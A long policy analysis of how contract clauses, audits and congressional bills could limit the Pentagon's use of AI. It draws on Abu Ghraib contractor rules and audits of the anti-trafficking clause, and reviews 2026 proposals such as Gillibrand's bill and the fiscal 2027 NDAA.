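| October 2009 | Congress | A ban on interrogation of the Pentagon's detainees by contractors, in force a year later |

A 2000 law let prosecutors charge the Pentagon's contractors in American courts for serious crimes abroad. CACI's interrogators worked under an Interior Department agreement, which officials had used to hire them faster. This made them harder to prosecute, because it was unclear whether the law covered them. Congress then extended the law to contractors of any federal agency who support the Pentagon's mission.

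The 2005 clause for contractors who accompany forces requires their staff to obey American law, treaties and certain orders of the regional commander. It puts into the contract duties that CACI's orders had not spelled out, much as Freeman and Dickinson recommended. But it still relies on contracting officers and their representatives, who had failed in Iraq. The Pentagon told GAO that it would require a trained representative for service contracts, including those that other agencies award on its behalf, unless an official approved a waiver. Auditors who later examined another clause on contractors' conduct found that officials often did not check whether contractors complied with it.

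Section 1038 of the defence authorisation act for 2010 forbids contractors to interrogate prisoners of war and other detainees in the Pentagon's custody, however the contractors are hired. The defence secretary can waive the ban for up to 60 days if national security requires it, but must notify Congress. The ban went further than the Interior memo, which had closed one purchasing route but left the Army free to hire interrogators through another.

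A ban on civilian contractors interrogating prisoners is easy to check. To find out whether a contractor received adequate training, an auditor has to find records and judge their quality, but seeing a contractor interrogate a prisoner is enough to establish a violation of the ban, unless there is a waiver. Officials who had ignored so many purchasing rules in 2003 might have ignored this one too, though it would have been hard to do so by accident.

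The ban covers the Pentagon's detainees but not the CIA's. Contractors can still work as interpreters, analysts and trainers of interrogators if military or civilian officials oversee them, and Titan, the other main contractor at Abu Ghraib, had supplied linguists. Congress acted more than five years after the photographs appeared, by which time the Army had been able to train more interrogators, so some of the decline in contract interrogation would probably have happened without the ban.

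The act also depended on contracts. A Pentagon regulation turned the ban into a standard clause, which contractors must pass on to subcontractors whose staff might deal with detainees. The clause states the law and lets the government treat a breach as a failure to perform the contract. Because the ban is law, the Pentagon cannot waive it for a favoured supplier, though it could waive a limit that existed only in the contract.

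### When the vendor sets the limit

At Abu Ghraib the state had to restrain its contractor, whereas with military AI the contractor has to restrain the state. Dickinson's and Freeman's proposals depend on a customer that wants the company to behave well, or at least has a legal duty to demand it. Under Hegseth's January 2026 memo, however, companies must now consent to every lawful use to get Pentagon work.

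The reversal affects monitoring most. A contracting officer's representative who catches an interrogator breaking the rules protects the Army from a bad supplier. If the same representative had to check whether military analysts were breaking a vendor's ban on surveillance, they would be reporting officers of their own department. Dickinson's independent monitors would help much more here than the additional staff Schooner wanted. The monitors would need access to classified systems, which the Pentagon would have to grant.

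Metzger's problem, however, mostly disappears. An intelligence officer who searches Americans' records with an AI model is a government official, so the Fourth Amendment applies to the search directly, whoever built the model. But a person whose phone records pass through a model on a classified network has no way to know about it, whereas the prisoners at Abu Ghraib knew what had happened to them, and soldiers had taken photographs.

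Minow discusses an earlier surveillance programme that resembles the AI disputes more closely than Abu Ghraib does. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness to search government and commercial databases for patterns that might reveal terrorist plots. Private companies and universities built much of the technology, and a civil liberties group had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to learn about their contracts. Congress ended the project's funding in 2003 after criticism from the press and from politicians on the left and right. Minow notes that data mining continued, with 199 federal projects under way or planned, and that parts of the original programme may have continued in secret.

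## What auditors found: the anti-trafficking clause and the Pentagon's AI purchases

Most rules about conduct are harder to check than the ban on contract interrogators. Auditors have probably tested the clause against human trafficking more often than any other conduct rule in military contracts. The U.S. Department of War's web page *CTIP Audits, Evaluations, and Inspections* lists 23 reports on trafficking and related subjects that GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general published between 2003 and 2024. The inspector general heads a watchdog office inside the department that also reports to Congress.

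### What the clause demands

American bases abroad depend on cooks, cleaners and builders from poorer countries, whom contractors often hire through labour brokers. Many of these workers borrow money to pay a recruitment fee, and the debt ties them to the job. Congress passed a law against trafficking in 2000 and in 2003 gave agencies the power to end contracts over it. Since 2007 the FAR has required an anti-trafficking clause in every federal contract.

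The current text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025), forbids contractors to use forced labour, buy sex, take away workers' passports, mislead recruits about pay or living conditions, or charge them recruitment fees. Any housing the contractor provides must meet the host country's standards. Recruitment fees include the cost of a visa, a medical examination or an airfare, even if the employer deducts it from wages or a broker collects it.

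A contractor that receives credible information about a violation must immediately tell the contracting officer and the agency's inspector general. It must give auditors reasonable access to its premises and staff, including those abroad, and protect workers who are victims or witnesses. For overseas work worth more than $700,000, it must also keep a compliance plan, post the plan at the workplace and certify every year that it has looked for abuses.

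If a contractor neglects these duties, the government can make it remove an employee or drop a subcontractor. It can also withhold payment, end the contract for default, or bar the company from new federal contracts (debarment), usually for up to three years. The main contractor must include the substance of the clause in all its subcontracts, and the subcontractors must do the same. The clause flows down from contractor to subcontractor, as is usual, whereas a developer's limits on its model have to take a different route.

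### Contracts without the clause

In 2008 Congress ordered the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate a sample of contracts with a heightened risk of trafficking. Between 2009 and 2012 the inspector general's staff visited 67 organisations at 46 installations and spoke to more than 200 contractor employees, according to the office's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense Combating Trafficking in Persons Program* (2014).

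The DoD Inspector General's first review, in South Korea, Japan and Guam, checked whether contracts included the anti-trafficking clause. In 2010 the Inspector General reported that half the sampled contracts either lacked the clause or had acquired it just before the inspectors arrived. By fiscal 2011 the share of sampled contracts with the clause had risen from 50% to 97%, according to *DoD IG Reviews Federal Program to Combat Human Trafficking* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group. The prospect of an inspection evidently contributed to the increase.

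The improvement did not reach every office. In 2017 the inspector general's staff went to Kuwait, after criminal investigators had confirmed that a company running military dining halls there was violating the clause. They reviewed 42 contracts and subcontracts, mainly ones worth more than $500,000 that employed low-skilled foreign workers. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Combat Trafficking in Persons in Kuwait* (2019) found that 5 of the 11 Air Force contracts lacked the main clause. Three more contained the 2009 version, which the government had replaced in 2015, and two did not give a date. One Air Force wing had already learned about missing clauses from an internal inspection and retrained its staff, but four of its contracts in the sample still lacked the clause.

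The DoD Inspector General's *Followup Evaluation of Report No. DODIG-2019-088* (2022) examined a new set of 46 contracts and found a similar pattern.

| | 2019 report | 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Army contracts and subcontracts with the clause | 26 of 26 | 30 of 30 |
| Air Force contracts with the clause | 6 of 11 | 11 of 16 |
| Air Force contracts with the current version | 1 of 11 | 11 of 16 |
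| Air Force contracts with instructions for monitoring it | 0 of 11 | 1 of 16 |

Neither sample was random enough to show how common the problem was across the Pentagon. But these were contracts in a country with a known trafficking problem, and most of the 2022 sample came after a very critical report. The Army probably did better partly because its contract-writing software alerts staff when a clause changes. An Air Force contracting officer told the auditors in the first review that the service had no specific procedure for this.

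### Who checked for violations

Including the clause was easier than monitoring compliance with it. The contracting officers' representatives on site report monthly on the contractor's performance. The 2019 evaluation examined several months of these reports for six Army and 11 Air Force contracts and found no mention of trafficking. Army representatives said they did not know they were supposed to look for it. One Army surveillance plan required a trafficking report every June and November, but nobody could find the latest one when the auditors asked for it.

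GAO found similar ignorance in Latin America and the Caribbean, where it interviewed 14 Army and Navy contracting officers and representatives for *Human Trafficking* (2021). Twelve did not know they had to monitor contractors for trafficking, and nine had taken the wrong training course. One official said that monitoring for trafficking might be a person's fifth or sixth additional duty. GAO also noted that the defence acquisition rules require surveillance but do not explain how to carry it out. Years earlier, Nick Schwellenbach, testifying for POGO, had told a House committee that the FAR relied on contractors to police themselves.

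Responsibility was just as unclear higher up. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had its own regulation on trafficking, but its staff told the DoD Inspector General that the Army's regional command should handle the problem in Kuwait. A senior officer there said he did not know the job had been delegated. Central Command's top lawyer said, "Who owns it? That's key." Its chief of staff had not heard of the conditions in the dining halls.

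The clause also depends on outside law, because it requires contractors to meet the host country's standards for housing and wages. Contracting offices had no process for finding out what Kuwaiti labour law required. When the inspector general recommended one, the Army and the Air Force both pointed to Central Command, which declined the role. The Pentagon's general counsel later decided that the existing process for legal advice was adequate. None of the 46 contracts in the 2022 review set out the specific Kuwaiti requirements. An "any lawful use" clause also leaves the rules to outside law, so it has the same weakness on a larger scale.

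The one clear success was an inspection team that an Army contracting brigade in Kuwait set up to visit workers' housing. In December 2016 the team found a contractor's employees living without mattresses or enough space, among numerous fire hazards. The brigade had formed the team from existing staff, without permanent posts, so a new commander could have dropped it. By 2022 the Army had written procedures for the team.

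### The dining contractor and the penalties

The company that prompted the Kuwait investigation ran dining halls on four American bases. In August 2016 the Army sent it a formal notice of 12 trafficking violations. Managers had physically abused workers, made them hand over their passports and paid them less than the minimum wage. An Army official wrote that the recruitment fees had created "a state of enslaved bondage".

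The clause gave the Army several ways to penalize the company, but the Army relied on the company to feed its troops. It had rejected all 23 companies that expressed interest in taking over the work, and estimated that serving packaged field rations instead would cost $575,000 a day. In January 2017 it extended the company's contract without competition. It proposed to debar the company in March, but in July it settled for an agreement that declared the company "presently responsible". That same month, the contracting officer warned of having no confidence that the company would comply once the Army stopped watching. The company later offered "huge cost savings" if the government did not insist on the Kuwaiti minimum wage. A new contractor won the work in February 2018.

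The company disputed parts of this account, saying that it had worked to improve housing after the notice and that its contract contained the 2007 version of the clause, which did not prohibit recruitment fees. If that version applied, the worst abuse in the case may not have broken the contract's explicit terms. A usage clause for AI could fail in the same way, because its list of forbidden uses may not cover a capability that nobody foresaw when the parties signed.

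In Kuwait, Army investigators found that four companies had violated trafficking rules between 2015 and 2017. The Army debarred one and reached an agreement with the dining company, and the other two withdrew from their work for a main contractor. Overall, GAO counted 15 trafficking cases involving contractors that the inspector general's criminal investigators closed from fiscal 2015 to 2020. Only two ended in debarment or a compliance agreement for a company. Some of the others led to warnings or action against an individual, and investigators found several to be unfounded.

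The Army should have recorded the two cases that ended in penalties as trafficking violations in the federal database that officials consult before awarding a contract, but it had not. GAO searched more than 2,500 entries and found none filed under trafficking. It also found that the inspector general had reported only 2 of the 15 cases to the Pentagon's trafficking office, which supplies figures for an annual report to Congress, so Congress did not see most of the inspector general's work.

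For its 2024 report, the most recent on the Pentagon's list, GAO asked the debarment offices of four agencies, including the Pentagon, about the previous two fiscal years. In that time, none had received a referral of a trafficking allegation that an inspector general had investigated, although the Pentagon's inspector general had investigated some.

The audits make it hard to believe that penalties were few because there was little trafficking, since most of the people responsible for noticing it were not looking. But the audits don't show how much trafficking there was, and contractors that feared debarment may well have behaved better because of the clause.

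### When a recommendation counts as done

By 2022 the DoD Inspector General judged that the Pentagon had met the intent of 14 of the 22 recommendations in the 2019 report. The other eight remained open, seven of them wholly or partly because of the Air Force's shortcomings. The inspector general had closed three of the eight in 2020, after the Air Force sent meeting minutes, training slides and similar evidence, but reopened them after checking contracts and finding that five still lacked the anti-trafficking clause.

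GAO has closed all six recommendations it made in 2021. According to GAO, the Army issued a guide for contracting staff, the Navy distributed a fact sheet, and the Pentagon resumed counting how many acquisition staff took the right course. These steps did what GAO had asked, but they don't show that a representative at a base now checks for confiscated passports. The Air Force's experience is a good reason to look at the contracts and reports themselves.

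### What made the audits possible

These audits found many failures, but they relied on conditions that AI usage clauses mostly lack. The anti-trafficking clause has a number, a date and a standard text, so an auditor can see within minutes which contracts lack it. Each contract has a contracting officer and usually a representative, whom the auditor can interview. The clause also requires contractors to let auditors in. In Kuwait, auditors visited desert camps and apartment buildings, talked to the workers who lived there, and could check bunks and passports themselves.

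A statute supported all of this. Congress ordered the first round of audits, and a later provision it passed led to GAO's 2021 report. The statute also makes the clause hard to remove. The administration has cut parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but as of March 2026 the regulation's *Solicitation provision and contract clause* still requires the trafficking clause in all solicitations and contracts.

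FAR clauses do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements such as the AI companies' 2025 deals, but an agency can adopt a standard clause as policy. The Army and Air Force Exchange Service, which runs shops on military bases, is not bound by the FAR, yet all five of its contracts in the Kuwait sample contained an anti-trafficking clause. The Pentagon could likewise require the same usage clause in every AI agreement, however it buys the AI.

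One doubt about whether such checks could work for AI is whether auditors would criticise their own department. The inspector general did so in the trafficking audits in Kuwait, where most of the findings were about officers and officials. Central Command rejected all four recommendations addressed to it in 2019. It later revised its regulation and began reporting known cases, although the auditors accepted that it did not need to name a single responsible headquarters in Kuwait.

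### Audits of the Pentagon's AI purchases

Audits of the Pentagon's AI buying have so far dealt with management more than conduct. In a 2025 report on other transaction agreements, GAO concluded that the Pentagon needed better contracting data to judge how effective these agreements are. Without a reliable list of the agreements, an auditor cannot draw a fair sample to check their usage clauses.

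In June 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, although many of its offices were already buying it. GAO had asked private companies what a buyer of AI should consider. It recommended that the department and each of the three military departments write guidance that drew on the answers, and the Pentagon agreed. The guidance would be a good place to tell contracting officers how to record and monitor limits on use, as the defence rules do for trafficking, but GAO mainly wanted officials to buy systems that work.

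A 2022 GAO report examined whether the Pentagon knew what AI it had. The department's first inventory, in 2021, counted 685 projects but left out classified ones, and GAO found that the department had no complete plan for finishing it. Civilian agencies must publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. The Pentagon has good reasons not to publish every military use of AI, but they do not apply to a classified list that inspectors with clearances could read.

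None of these three audits tested whether anyone had obeyed a limit on what a model may do. They resemble the earliest trafficking reviews, in which auditors had to check whether a contract included the clause before anyone could ask about compliance. Outsiders cannot yet check whether most of the AI agreements include such limits.

### Fewer auditors and testers

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Pentagon inspector general's office kept its career auditors and continued to publish reports. Still, an inspector general who can be dismissed without notice has a reason to avoid the subjects that matter most to the White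 House, and the military use of AI is now one of them. GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head.

Four months later, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Hegseth said that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The office does not police contracts, but its tests are among the few sources of independent evidence about how often an AI system makes mistakes. Vendors rely on such evidence when they argue that a model is too unreliable for a particular use.

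Tillipman describes how the contracting workforce is also shrinking, and in February 2025 the Pentagon announced it would cut its civilian staff by 5 to 8%. Software could make up for some of the loss, since it can check thousands of contracts for a missing clause much faster than a person can. But the main failure the trafficking audits found was that people on site did not look for violations, often because they had too many other duties. Monitoring an AI usage clause would add to those duties and require technical knowledge that few of them have.

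### What an auditor of a usage clause would need

An auditor would first need a definition of the forbidden use that two people would apply the same way. Inspectors could agree on whether a worker had his passport, but they would probably disagree on whether a search was "mass" surveillance, or whether an analyst's tracking of an American was "deliberate", the word in OpenAI's published terms. A contract could add an easier test, such as counting any request to track the movements of a person in the United States for more than a day, unless the analyst has recorded a legal authority for it. Such a test would miss some abuses and catch some legitimate work, but an auditor could count the results and ask officials to explain them.

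The next requirement is logs, because the subjects of a classified search cannot complain to an inspector as a worker in Kuwait could. The logs would have to record each request, who made it, the answer, the data the model searched and the purpose the analyst gave. They would also have to cover models that run inside another company's software, such as Maven. Records can be missing when nobody is obliged to keep them, as the Navy's usage records were in the Bitmanagement case.

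The number of records an auditor reads matters too. Suppose one request in a thousand breaks the rule. A random sample of 300 requests would have about a 26% chance of including a violation, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Reading that many is feasible, especially with software, but a visit to a few offices would prove very little. Auditors could improve their odds by concentrating on requests flagged by a vendor's classifier, as long as they also drew some at random to look for violations the classifier missed.

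The inspector general's staff already audit classified programmes and can report to Congress in classified form, so clearance is less of an obstacle than it seems. But the defence secretary may stop an audit that requires access to intelligence or operational plans if he decides that national security demands it, and Congress must then be told. Many uses of AI that a vendor would want to forbid involve such intelligence or plans.

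Finally, someone has to order the audit and answer for the result. An inspector general can choose to examine an AI agreement without any new law, but the trafficking reviews continued because Congress required them, and the follow-up in Kuwait worked because the same office returned to check on its own recommendations. A company and the Pentagon can agree to keep logs and let an inspector in, but their contract cannot require a future inspector general to review those logs three years later.

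## Bills that would put the limits into law

Congress can order the audits that a contract cannot guarantee, but its existing laws on military AI mostly require the Pentagon to report to committees. In 2026 several senators proposed outright bans on certain uses, and a Senate committee wrote some of those bans into the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, members attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own.

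### What Congress has already enacted

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains what the main ones require.

Section 1061 now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. Earlier acts already required yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The committees should therefore know if the Pentagon has quietly replaced the 2023 text.

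No vendor could learn this much through its contract. But section 1061 does not limit waivers, and the Pentagon does not have to tell the committees when it extends one. Software that only proposes targets needs no waiver, so it would not appear in the notices.

Section 1533 creates a team to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The team must also set up a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI, which could partly serve as a usage clause covering every vendor's models. But Congress set no standard that a model or a use has to meet. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments in January 2028, while Defense Secretary Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release. The assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model used only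 by a small targeting cell could go unassessed. The Pentagon must brief the committees within 30 days of each major milestone.

Section 1535 sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must cover guardrails that preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse, along with forecasts of more advanced AI. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months.

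These sections give Congress information but do not forbid any use. Anthropic's clause forbade two uses and gave nobody the information to check them.

### Gillibrand's bill

On 2 June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). She had no co-sponsors at launch and planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the NDAA, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

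The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to choose nuclear targets or launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI on information about Americans in the United States to track them, map their contacts, give them a threat score or compile a dossier on them. It would ban developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they fire at objects, not people. The secretary would have to certify to Congress, 30 days before fielding a weapon, that it fits an exception.

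Gillibrand's definition of an autonomous weapon follows the directive's and covers systems that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. S. 4697, another bill before the U.S. Congress, covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the "or", a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an officer might count as autonomous under S. 4697, since it engages its target alone, unless the bill exempts it elsewhere. Gillibrand's definition avoids that problem but leaves out software that picks targets for an officer to strike.

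Gillibrand's bill covers that software separately, listing AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such a use in writing, after testing, legal review and arrangements for keeping logs. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying each category and name the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

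The bill would also add a contract clause requiring any company that supplies a frontier model to report, within 72 hours, theft of the model's weights, tampering or a foreign infiltration attempt, and, within seven days, a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour. A "covered contract" includes any "other agreement" to develop, host or integrate AI for the Pentagon, so the clause would cover the other transaction agreements that ordinary procurement clauses miss. But the duty applies only to models that the secretary designates as frontier models. The bill also does not require contractors to pass the clause on to their suppliers, so a developer that sells only through an integrator such as Palantir could argue that the duty does not apply to it.

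The secretary could not waive the ban on autonomous weapons. To field a weapon outside the exceptions, the Pentagon would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The bill would limit Senate debate on the resolution to ten hours, so a minority could not block a vote indefinitely. The permission would expire after three years.

### One search under the ban

Under the bill, a military analyst could not ask a model to follow forty phones that appeared at a protest in Ohio, because the search would track people in the United States. OpenAI's amended contract seems to forbid this search too, but only when the analyst uses OpenAI's models. The bill would bind the whole Defense Department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, whichever company's model the analyst used. It would not bind the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

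The analyst might still find an exception. The ban does not apply to force protection or counterintelligence work that assesses a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people or property. If the protest took place outside a recruiting office, a military lawyer might accept that this exception applies. The bill also permits activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented basis. That exception comes at the end of a list of six forbidden purposes, so it could apply to all six or only to the last, and Pentagon lawyers would be the first to decide which.

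If no exception applied, the Pentagon would need a new law to run the search, because the procedure for a joint resolution covers only weapons and the bill has no waiver for surveillance.

Congress might never learn of a breach, because the Pentagon would not have to report illegal searches. It would have to notify the committees before it first used AI for domestic analysis of this kind, and brief them yearly. Contractors would have to report some incidents, but the list leaves out misuse by the customer unless the secretary adds it. An inspector general could find an illegal search in the logs, which is an improvement on the present contracts.

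The bill sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. The protesters could ask a court to review the Pentagon's conduct under general administrative law, but they would first need evidence that they had been surveilled. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people who only suspect secret surveillance cannot challenge it.

The model's vendor could be better placed to challenge a search banned by statute. If its contract allows "all lawful purposes", the search would fall outside the contract, even if the vendor had never negotiated a limit on surveillance. The vendor would still have to discover the search and show a loss.

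### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Gillibrand's bill has not advanced on its own, but the Senate Armed Services Committee included related limits in its fiscal 2027 NDAA, S. 4784. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also draws substantially on the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language.

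The committee's text would turn the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses. The text would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would not prohibit using it to choose nuclear targets. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association finds these protections less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

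Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kelly's amendment would in effect override the president's June order to rewrite the directive. The president could no longer drop human judgment from the rules by reissuing the directive, but the Pentagon would still decide what counts as "appropriate levels of human judgment." The committee also did not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether officials could keep using it.

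The House version, H.R. 8800, is much looser. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures that identify the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House draft for not strengthening human control.

Disputes over other subjects have delayed both bills. Senators Kelly and Elissa Slotkin voted against the Senate bill in committee even though it contained AI limits they supported. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) claims credit for the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" and attributes her vote to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the war in Iran. A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 14 July, when the 50 to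 46 vote in favor fell short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, with a bill on voter eligibility attached. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists further attempts, up to 27 July, to start the Senate debate.

On 18 September, POGO (2026) expected the two chambers to begin conference negotiations over a final text, perhaps using only the Senate committee's version. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include limits. The bill therefore appears to still be under negotiation in early December, with the Senate's limits neither enacted nor dropped. That would not be unusual, since the House voted on the previous year's final text on 10 December.

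### Banning a use or dictating a clause

The Senate bill would also regulate AI through contract terms. Section 1637, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would order the Pentagon to change its procurement rules so that AI companies cannot train commercial products on government data without permission. Companies would have to certify that they comply, and could face fines or lose the contract if they did not. An armed service's acquisition executive could exempt a vendor for national security reasons by notifying the Pentagon's chief AI officer, without having to tell Congress. Section 1635 would ban buying from companies that share software flaws with hostile countries, but the secretary could waive that ban only by certifying the need to the defence committees in writing.

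| | Direct ban on a use | Clause that Congress requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Anyone | Anyone can read the standard wording, but perhaps not the contracts |
| Who decides what it means? | Pentagon lawyers, then a court if someone can sue | The Pentagon drafts it, and a court may rule in a dispute with the vendor |
| Who enforces it, and when? | Senior officials beforehand if the law requires approval, then auditors and Congress | Contracting officers, usually after a breach |
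| Who gets a hearing? | Only people to whom Congress gives one | The vendor |
| Who can change it? | Congress | Congress can drop the requirement, and the Pentagon can reword the clause |

A direct ban is more transparent than a required contract clause and harder to amend. A clause works well for controlling a contractor, because an official can withhold payment. It works poorly for controlling the military, because the department that broke the rule would also be the one enforcing it. That is a good reason to use a ban for surveillance and a clause for incident reports, as Gillibrand's bill does. The ban on contract interrogators used both methods.

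Congress could also bar the Pentagon from demanding "any lawful use" language in contracts, which neither Gillibrand's bill nor section 1637 would do. Vendors could then bargain for limits again, but those limits would still differ from company to company, whereas a ban on a particular use would apply to all of them.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that a statute can quickly become outdated when models change every few months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. But the protection would lapse if Congress missed the deadline. Broad standards such as "appropriate" judgment stay current longer but leave more to the Pentagon's discretion. Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics told Defense One that Gillibrand's bill mostly puts long-standing norms on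 paper. If so, it would disrupt less than its opponents fear.

Amending a statute is slow, and the fight over this year's NDAA shows that a dispute about voting rules could delay a sensible correction. A fast-track vote would help, but Gillibrand's bill provides one only for weapons. The executive branch is not always faster, and it left the first version of Directive 3000.09 in place for years.

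Some opponents object that Gillibrand's bill would "prohibit" military uses of AI. González, a critic of the Pentagon's position quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls that description misleading. It is accurate for most autonomous weapons but not for target recommendations, which would need only approval and notice. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, has also urged caution, saying that troops "have to be very careful" with AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

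Secrecy is a harder problem for Gillibrand's approval procedure. A joint resolution is public, so Congress could not approve a secret weapon by name without revealing that it exists. Congress already funds secret programmes through classified annexes and could use a similar method here, but the public would then lose much of the transparency a statute offers. The reporting rule in section 1061 balances secrecy and transparency better, because it requires an unclassified notice and allows a secret annex.

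The president could also argue that because the Constitution makes him commander in chief, Congress may not direct how he fights. But the Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, such as the ban on contract interrogators. The president's argument is stronger against a law that dictates a particular operation than against one that rules out a type of weapon or protects Americans from surveillance. Even so, a president may sign a limit and reserve the right to interpret it, as George W. Bush did in 2005 when Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees.

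### Who would make the Pentagon comply

A statutory ban still depends on officials obeying it and on others checking that they do. Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025 despite a law requiring notice to Congress. The Senate's NDAA would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

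Congress can respond by withholding money, holding hearings or asking questions, but only if its members take an interest. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the AI Futures Steering Committee, which the Pentagon had to establish by 1 April. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. The law does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone, so it may have set up the committee on time without saying so.
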